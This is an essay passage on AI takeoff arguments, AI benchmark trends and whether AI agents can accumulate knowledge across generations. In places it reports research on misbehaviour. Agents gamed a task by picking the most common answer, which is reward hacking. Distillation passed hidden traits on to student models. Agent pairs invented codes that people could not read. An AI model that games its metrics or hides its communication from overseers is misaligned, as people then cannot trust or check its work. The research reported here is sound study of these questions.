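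The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the analogy of someone who has studied physics for years and may learn abstract algebra far faster than a beginner. A graph of that person's skill at algebra would show a sudden leap, but only because they had not been trying to learn it before.

A gradual takeoff in Christiano's sense could still be very fast. He calls a takeoff gradual if the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% until AI abruptly ends the world.

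Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim directly for general ability. But he calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because it goes from "the circumstances were different" to "progress will be smooth" without explaining why smoothness should be the default. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go performance.

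I think each side's criticism of the other is right, since the human case does not show what happens under steady selection for usefulness, and such selection does not guarantee smooth progress.

### Two questions about developers

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply. He gave a 50% probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

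Behind the first number are three possible reasons why other species lack anything like human culture.

| Main reason | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until other mental abilities are well developed | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Culture would be useful, but natural selection does not favour it directly | 45% | Christiano's reply holds |
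| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve before those other abilities | 15% | A jump is more likely |

The first reason is that a small gain in copying fidelity makes a chain of learners last much longer. The second is that culture requires both a speaker and a listener, and the listener might be deceived or might never return the favour. Ngo notes, however, that other kinds of altruism overcame this obstacle, probably by starting among relatives. The third reason would apply if infants can learn language only because earlier selection had improved their general abilities.

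Ngo gives a lower figure for the second question because researchers can overlook a good idea for a long time. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. How much such an oversight matters depends on how ideas combine with computing power. If an idea is equivalent to a fixed amount of extra computation, finding it late makes little difference. If it multiplies the value of all the computation available, a tenfold improvement adds the equivalent of 9 units when developers have 1 unit and 9,000 when they have 1,000. Ngo suspects that AI has moved towards the second case.

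Developers may also be unable to select for what they want. Ngo thought it plausible that they would train AI on the tasks that are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carried over to other tasks. This prediction has held up well, since much recent progress has come from mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check.

Christiano's reply holds only if the answer to both questions is yes. If the questions are independent, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The other 85% is the probability that this reply fails and the human example remains as evidence for a sudden takeoff, not the probability of a sudden takeoff itself. Ngo moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because the argument covers a small share of what matters. He adds that economic effects might stay gradual even if developers miss something important, because people can do the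 parts of a job that an AI cannot, whereas an animal has to manage everything by itself.

### Learning that dies with the learner

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed a more specific explanation of the human jump. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while its genes go through one round of natural selection. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than through genes. In Pope's view, our ancestors' brains improved steadily, and the jump came when culture stopped most of this loss.

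AI training has no waste on that scale to eliminate. Developers put most of their computation into training a few large models, rather than training millions of networks separately and discarding them all to make one small change to the design. Pope therefore expects no AI equivalent of the human jump, although he thinks AI could still take off quickly if it began to automate AI research.

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI safety, answered that nobody understands the human jump well enough to draw this conclusion. Other animals also pass on information outside their genes, for instance when parents teach their young or the young imitate them. About a tenth of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's brain are "mirror neurons", which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. If animals had that much capacity for imitation, a lack of it may not be what held other species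 back.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A neuron's response to an action does not show that the animal can learn the action by watching, and the chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested solved only 10% of the problems whose solutions they had seen. Kulveit's more general point is stronger. He imagines ancestors who can already repeat long messages and would gain a 50% advantage from one particular 128-bit message, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible messages of that length. Better hearing or memory would not help them until somebody found that message, and then they would gain the advantage at once. If culture began with a lucky discovery of this kind, a similar one could also lie ahead for AI.

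Kulveit also doubts that AI learns as efficiently as Pope implies. When a user explains something new to a model, the model has usually lost it by the next conversation, because conversations do not normally change a model's weights. The lesson lasts only if a developer later trains on it or the product stores a note. Pope is right about training, but models in use still lose much of what they learn, somewhat as animals do. It is unclear how much this slows progress, and that question matters more for takeoff than the history of chimpanzees does.

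### If Merge was the threshold

Chomsky's version of the innate account provides the mechanism Yudkowsky needs to argue for a sudden takeoff. If Merge has no halfway form, earlier selection for culture could not have produced it gradually, so Christiano's reply fails. Pinker's version provides no such mechanism, since it holds that the language faculty evolved in small steps because communication was useful. The case for a sudden takeoff therefore depends on whether grammar arose suddenly, not just on whether it is innate.

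If today's models have already learned an equivalent of Merge, general ability should have followed soon afterwards in many fields at once, but it did not. Their reasoning kept improving long after they had mastered ordinary grammar. On this reading, the models have already passed the threshold that was supposed to matter, and the account gives no reason to expect another.

If the models still lack Merge, their abilities may jump when they acquire it. Until then, they should fail to combine ideas in new ways, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction. A defender of this account can always claim that the limit is higher, but each open problem a model solves leaves fewer failures that the lack of Merge could explain.

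Gaining Merge might still improve a machine greatly, but we can't estimate by how much from the difference between apes and people. Merge supposedly took our ancestors from having no science to being able to develop it, while a machine that gained Merge today would already have absorbed most of science and added to it.

### If accumulated knowledge was the threshold

On the cultural account, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to gain knowledge faster than they lost it. A language model does not have to cross it, because developers supply a large part of humanity's recorded knowledge in the first training run. That knowledge grows more slowly than the models do, so gains should come as the networks get better at using it. Language should not produce a second jump, because models have had access to what language made possible from the start.

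This stock is sometimes called a culture overhang, meaning recorded knowledge that an AI can absorb quickly because people have already produced it. The overhang depends on the knowledge in the text, not the amount of text. A complete transcript of everything anyone said in 1500 would be enormous, but a model trained on it would learn no modern physics.

The overhang could lead to a slowdown. People have put their knowledge into forms that others can learn from, such as textbooks and worked examples, so a model might quickly catch up with what people know and then have to make its own discoveries. Suppose that each year a model absorbs half of the human knowledge it hasn't yet learned and makes discoveries worth 2% of the original stock. Its yearly gains would be 52%, 27%, 14.5% and about 8% of that stock, and would keep falling towards 2%. Ngo raised the related problem that, even if language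 is the key ingredient, language models may soon run short of text to learn from.

The overhang could also lead to a jump. A weak model can read every book on how people deceive themselves without checking its own answers for the same mistakes, or read good and bad arguments without being able to tell them apart. If its judgement passed a certain level, it might suddenly be able to use everything it had read.

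Arithmetic shows when this would look like a jump. Suppose a task has several steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake ruins the result.

| Steps in the task | 90% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |
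| **Average of the four** | **18%** | **54%** | **87%** |

A single step of improvement takes the longest task from nearly impossible to more likely than not to succeed, but the average success rate rises more evenly because each task has its own threshold. General ability would jump only if many valuable tasks became possible at about the same level of reliability or depended on the same missing skill, and the cultural account doesn't imply either.

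### Thresholds that do not depend on language

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the human thresholds of language and science may not carry over to AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They still expect AI to cross thresholds, for other reasons.

Poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back in a way that never affected humans. Solving these problems might make models' existing abilities much more useful. Kulveit points to the same weakness, and it is the most concrete candidate on their list.

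Human ability may also have depended on several components that all had to be good enough. If overall performance is the product of ten components, and nine are at full strength while one is at a tenth, bringing that one to full strength improves performance tenfold. This shows how improving a single weak component could matter so much, but it doesn't show that AI is held back by only one.

Finally, AI systems could build better AI systems, which could then build even better ones. Progress would speed up if each improvement made a larger one possible, but it would die away if the improvements kept getting smaller. Pope also accepts this route to a fast takeoff. It is a serious reason to expect one, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support it, because chimpanzees never redesigned their own brains.

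Given this concession, the evolutionary argument can still show that small changes sometimes have very large effects, but not which change AI needs. Evidence for each proposed threshold therefore has to come from AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophic even if it arrives gradually, and they regard possible thresholds as a reason to act early.

### The record of AI progress

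The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature.

There was also a step up at the start. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while the best model of the older kind scored 135.2. At the older rate, that gain would have taken about 15 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a one-off improvement and a trend two to three times as fast in three of the four measures of ability it examined.

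This is the closest thing to a threshold in the record, and a supporter of the innate account might cite it as evidence. A reasoning model works on its own earlier output, which loosely resembles how Merge applies to its own results. But older models could also write out their steps, and the improvement does not look general. Progress sped up on three measures that consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It is based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

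The timing is uncertain as well. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Several accelerating curves also fit well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress moved to a faster steady rate or is still speeding up.

A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches about 168 in early November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, which puts it about five months ahead of that line. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, also lists 174 as the current record. One model a few months ahead of the trend is far from a takeoff, and some of the difference may come from changes in how Epoch calculates the scores, since it has given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both 166 and 169.

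Progress remains uneven between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

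### What the forecasts missed

Gradual improvement can still surprise forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but almost everyone else expected too little progress.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
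| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

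These errors concern the speed of progress more than its shape. Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and neither involves a threshold. He set his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend that followed, but the faster trend continued. He also misread percentages, overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

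The statistical model behind Epoch's mathematics index shows how a steady gain can look like a leap. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take *a* = 1 and let ability rise in equal steps of two, from four below the difficulty to four above it. The probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only the middle of this sequence might think that the model had crossed a threshold, although its ability rose by the same amount each time. The rapid rise on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence for one.

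By the same arithmetic, a steady rise in θ does not rule out a sudden change in what AI does in the world, just as a pile of uranium can grow brick by brick until it goes critical. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but this does not settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both would expect ordinary growth at this stage.

It is too early to judge even the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power.

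### Which readings survive

The record of AI progress counts most heavily against the claim that models lack an operation needed to think anything new. It also counts against the idea that general ability comes with learning grammar, since the largest change in the pace of progress came years after models became fluent.

A general slowdown at the edge of human knowledge looks unlikely too. Models have gone beyond that edge in mathematics while the index continued to rise, but there they could practise against a reliable checker. In fields without one, such as history or management, they might still improve quickly until they know what experts know and then slow down. Hong's results are compatible with this, though a model can also fail at real work because of poor memory or because it loses track of a long task.

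Nothing so far resembles a sudden ability to use the whole culture overhang. Models have become much better at using what people have written, but the improvement has been uneven and has taken several years. This trend does not rule out a sudden jump later, whether from using the culture overhang, from better memory, or from AI systems that improve one another.

The most useful evidence would come from subjects that developers have not targeted and where no program can grade the answers. If models gained a missing general operation, scores in these subjects should rise sharply at the same time as scores in mathematics, without new training material for each subject. If models advance by absorbing knowledge and practising, scores in these subjects should rise more slowly, and mainly when developers find better examples or better ways to judge answers. Epoch's measures cover too little outside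 mathematics and programming to distinguish these patterns.

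## Whether AI systems can accumulate a culture of their own

Language models started with knowledge people had already accumulated. AI systems would begin to accumulate a culture of their own if they built on one another's discoveries faster than they lost them, without people preserving and sorting those discoveries.

Suppose each generation keeps a share *r* of the knowledge it inherits and adds discoveries equal to a share *d* of that knowledge. The stock of knowledge is then multiplied by *r* + *d* each generation, so it grows only if *r* + *d* is above 1. Perfect copying without discovery leaves it unchanged. If each generation keeps 80% and adds 15%, the stock shrinks to 36% of its original size after 20 generations. If each adds 25% instead, it grows to about 2.7 times its original size.

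### Faster than speech

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (March 2025), Patel made the case to Henrich for a sharp jump. An AI can copy everything it knows instead of teaching a pupil for years, and its successors could exchange internal states instead of words. If a company staffed by AI worked well, its owners could copy the whole organisation a thousand times.

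AI systems can transmit information far faster than people can by speaking. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that human speech conveys about 39 bits per second. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 112 billion bits. Transmitting them would take about 90 years at the speed of speech and about 11 seconds over a network connection of 10 gigabits per second.

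Henrich, who said he had no strong opinions about AI, agreed that it had "great potential for expanding the collective brain", but worried that perfect copying might remove sources of innovation. Many innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. Others came from chance meetings, and companies in Silicon Valley cite one another's patents more often when their employees use the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also keep giving people new problems, whereas a population of AIs might be too uniform and too sheltered. A culture copied exactly might also stop working a decade later because its surroundings had changed, though Henrich thought that keeping many variants could solve this problem.

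### Copying weights

Copying a file is exact, so a copied model keeps everything that training put into its weights, and *r* is 1. But all the copies start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6, look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code, as well as writing text.) The agents ran their own experiments, posted findings to a forum and exchanged code. When they were free to choose their own approaches, they soon settled on the same few. They improved faster and ended with better results when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction.

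Copies that have learned different things are also hard to recombine. Averaging their weights often works if they started from the same model, as Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022, but in models with different designs the weights do not correspond. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents work on this harder case for nearly 12 days. The agents had to use 141 trained models, without any training text, to set the weights of a new model whose dimensions matched none of them. They reduced its prediction error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte of text, which closed 62% of the gap to a GPT-2 model of similar size. The best method mainly transferred which pieces of text tend to follow which. The new model still predicted text much less well than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so most of what the 141 models had learned did not carry over.

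### Learning from a stronger model

When developers change a model's design, they therefore usually pass knowledge on through training. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested this on handwritten digits in 2015. A large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when trained to match the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After one adjustment to how readily it answered "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities had shown which other digits looked slightly like a 3.

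Written answers contain less information than full probabilities, but a model can still learn a great deal from them. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples generated with the help of its reasoning model R1. That model scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead had it practise on problems by itself.

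Distillation can also transmit traits that no human reader would notice in the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, a student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This generally worked only when teacher and student had started from the same model, so this kind of transmission may be possible only between closely related models.

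A weaker model can learn from a stronger one without changing its weights. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent was given the symptoms and the other the remedies, and every character they sent used up time. Under a tight time limit, the strongest models invented compressed codes that people could not read, but only if they could discuss their performance between rounds. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, invented no codes but could learn an existing one by watching others use it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see this as a sign that mixed groups of models could develop cumulative culture, though this would also require later agents to improve the codes they learn.

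### Text that nobody checks

Most human culture reaches models as text, and models now write text that other models read. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase sentences 50 times, each time given only the previous version. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it soon started repeating earlier sentences. One kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the researchers let the models sometimes choose less probable words, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer.

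More variety did not improve the sentences, because nothing in the process favoured better ones over worse ones. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information became more distorted as chains of translations grew longer. Less random word choice and stricter instructions reduced the distortion, so the settings that protect accuracy also make a chain repeat itself. Judging a model by one rewrite can miss such problems. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) points out that small biases can accumulate until different starting texts converge on similar results.

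Training models on text from earlier models carries the same risk, with any deterioration now built into the models' weights. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied it over ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model, and that copy wrote the next set. Any deterioration therefore came from the text, not from repeatedly training the same model.

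Rare things disappeared first. The least common quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived all ten. Sampling explains part of this loss. A fact that appears on average once in 50,000 passages has a 37% chance of being absent from a new set of that size, compared with 0.7% for a fact that appears five times.

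Guo and colleagues measured structure by how consistently sentences with similar meanings took similar forms. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, because the models made the language more regular, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made almost no difference. When the researchers instead kept the 70% that another model found most useful for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries, the score was 0.48 at the end. The language still lost some variety, as the share of irregular verb forms fell by 15%.

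This filter tested whether a passage was useful to a reader but did not check whether it was true. The experiment also measured language rather than knowledge. Each generation's text replaced the last, which is harsher than ordinary practice. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when model-written text was added to the original human data rather than replacing it.

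### Generations that beat one long life

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave the clearest demonstration that artificial learners can accumulate skills. The learners were small networks trained by trial and reward on tasks such as working out a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order, and finding a short route between cities. Each new learner could at first watch the best performer of the previous generation, but it saw that performer less and less over time and had to act alone by the end.

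In one version, each generation was a new network that started with random weights. On the digit task, the second generation did better than a single network trained for as long as five generations. On the route task, this took two generations, and later gains were small.

Inheritance explains only part of this advantage. The single network tended to settle early on a mediocre method, and partly resetting its weights helped even when it had no other network to watch. Combining resets with inheritance worked best. The researchers also chose which network the next generation would watch, so the learners did not have to work out which one to copy.

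A related experiment supports Henrich's worry about fidelity. Before some of these tests, the learners practised with an artificial demonstrator whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. Learners whose demonstrator was too accurate later accumulated less on the digit task, apparently because they relied on copying and explored too little. Learners with a very poor demonstrator did no better, since they had little reason to watch it.

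### Shared notes and code

Teams of language models mostly pass on what they learn through written notes and computer code. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much gets lost in notes. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, in which an agent could earn up to five marks in each "life". Either one agent played eight lives and remembered everything, or eight agents played one life each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All the rules could be stated within that limit, and agents that received such a statement nearly always succeeded.

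All six models learned less in the chain than a single agent did over the same number of lives. After eight generations, four of them had learned about as much as a single agent learns in four lives, and the other two about as much as it learns in three or fewer. To find the cause, Liu also ran versions in which either the note writers or the new players could see the full record of earlier lives. The table shows the average scores in lives five to eight for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten worlds where its chain fell furthest behind the single agent.

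| How the agent learned about earlier lives | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing them | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through the recorded events. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Working out a rule could take several lives, and an agent that had seen only one clue did not identify that clue as worth writing down.

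Gains and losses of facts in the notes also reached a balance. Across all 56 worlds, 89% of the facts that were right in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes were still right in the next note, and 14% of the missing facts appeared in it. If false statements are ignored, the share of facts in the notes should level off at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. It levelled off at about 50%, although the agents' average scores were still rising in the eighth life.

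Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, seem to recommend discarding the record instead of keeping it. Their agents tried to improve computer programs, but as their histories grew, they made smaller and smaller changes and stalled. On a programming-contest problem, a stalled team of four that carried on gained another 1.4%. When the researchers erased everything except the team's best program and started the agents afresh, the team gained 9.2% at about 60% of the cost.

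The two results are compatible because the useful knowledge was in different places. Tan and colleagues kept a working program that already contained most of the useful discoveries, and an automatic score showed that it worked. Liu's agents had not yet found the rules, so the evidence was the only useful thing they could inherit. A community of agents probably needs both finished work that any agent can build on and an archive of evidence to consult when they are stuck.

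The agents in *Agora* had something close to this. They published 1,703 results, ideas and checks in a shared archive, and the best method drew on a chain of 145 of these contributions from 15 accounts. They too converged on one approach until the researchers added displays of neglected ideas. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no comparison group, so it shows that the agents built on earlier work but not how much they gained from it.

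*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents that shared their successes and failures. The team needed 34 experiments to improve the training of a small language model by an amount that took the single agent 65. Starting from the team's best version, the team found seven further improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. The team's agents also criticised one another's proposals before testing them, so sharing results was not the only difference.

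A shared archive does not always help agents. In *SciMARS* (2026), a team of agents solved 11 of 38 scientific tasks with or without a shared memory, and 14 when the software around the agents also adapted to each task. *CORAL* (2026) notes that agents may simply forget to read the archive or add to it.

Some cultures also seem to depend on what their early members happen to invent. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents with limited lifespans in a simulated world where only their documents outlived them. Later agents built on some of these documents, and differences between runs could be traced to particular inventions and forms of organisation.

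### Learning after deployment

As Kulveit noted, what a model learns during use lasts only if somebody records it. Liu's results suggest that this need not be a serious problem, because a new agent could make full use of another's record. But Tan and colleagues' agents did worse as their own histories grew, and records of millions of conversations are far too long for any model to read at once.

Developers can get around this by training the next model on selected records. A lesson from one conversation can then reach every copy of the new model, which no human teacher could achieve. Which lessons reach the new model depends on which records the developers select and how many they are willing and allowed to use.

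### What bandwidth cannot supply

Henrich's example of bitter cassava shows why sharing knowledge quickly is not enough to accumulate a culture. The plant contains cyanide, and a simple rinse improves the taste but leaves enough poison to build up over time. People in South America developed a long process that removes it, without needing to understand why it worked. Families who processed their cassava more thoroughly stayed healthier, and others copied them. When the plant reached Africa, people who ate it without the full process developed goitre. The process improved through its effects on people's health, which took a long time to appear.

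*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that more bandwidth eventually stops helping. Each learner in a chain makes one new observation, updates an estimate of how often three outcomes occur, and passes the estimate on through a limited channel. With less than about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first. With 7.5 to 10 bits, they often improved for a while and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication, and progress then depended on the observations. A fraction of a bit could determine whether knowledge accumulated, which supports the idea that humans needed only a small advantage over other apes.

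AI agents have so far done best where experiments are quick. The agents of Wen and colleagues worked with small models that took less than two hours to train. On a scale where 0 is no better than the weak teacher and 1 is as good as training on correct answers, the agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven. A cancer trial cannot run at that speed. If each discovery takes ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for an experiment, even instant thinking would make the cycle only six times as fast. Agents can run many experiments in parallel, but not when each one depends on the result of the last.

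The test also has to measure the right thing. Wen and colleagues found that their agents exploited shortcuts, such as picking the most common answer to a mathematics problem because it is often correct. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to apply the idea.

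Many subjects have no such score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that teams of agents recovered known findings and made new ones on tasks without such a score. But it cites studies in which AI research systems assessed novelty unreliably and showed poor research judgement.

### From one generation of models to the next

In the team experiments, several teams improved the training of a small language model, but the agents' own models did not change, and the small model did not take over the agents' work. To cross the threshold, AI systems would have to make discoveries that help their successors make more.

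There are early examples of such a gain. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%. If every generation saved 1%, halving the training time would take about 69 generations, so individual gains would need to be larger or much more frequent to matter.

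AI systems could also accumulate culture through mathematical proofs like those of 2026. Once published, these proofs can become training text for the next models, and a proof checker is a far stricter filter than the one Guo and colleagues used. AI systems can therefore already add to mathematical knowledge with hardly any copying errors. But people still choose many of the problems and maintain the proof libraries, so for now the proofs add to human culture more than they form a separate one.

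### How to tell whether the threshold has been passed

Cook and colleagues define cultural accumulation as a chain of *G* generations, each with an amount of experience *T*, doing better than a single learner with experience *G* × *T*. Long-lived learners can get stuck, so a fairer comparison would also give the single learner regular fresh starts, so that the only difference is what the generations inherit.

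For AI research, this would mean running two series of agent teams with the same model, computing budget and human sources. Each team in one series would inherit everything the previous teams had written and built, while each team in the other would start with only the human sources. Nobody would pick the best results by hand, and the researchers would measure progress on problems the agents had never been able to test themselves against.

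Researchers could then estimate *r* by checking how many of one team's confirmed findings the next team can still use, and *d* by counting the new findings the next team adds, weighted by their importance. AI systems would have passed the threshold if *r* + *d* stayed above 1 for many generations. A short run could be misleading, since the unfiltered text in Guo and colleagues' study improved for three generations before it fell below its starting point.

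As a second test, developers could train a small version of each new model twice, once with the discoveries AI systems had made since the last model and once without them. The difference between the two versions would show what AI had contributed. If that contribution grew from one model to the next while the human contribution stayed the same, AI systems would be accumulating a culture of their own.
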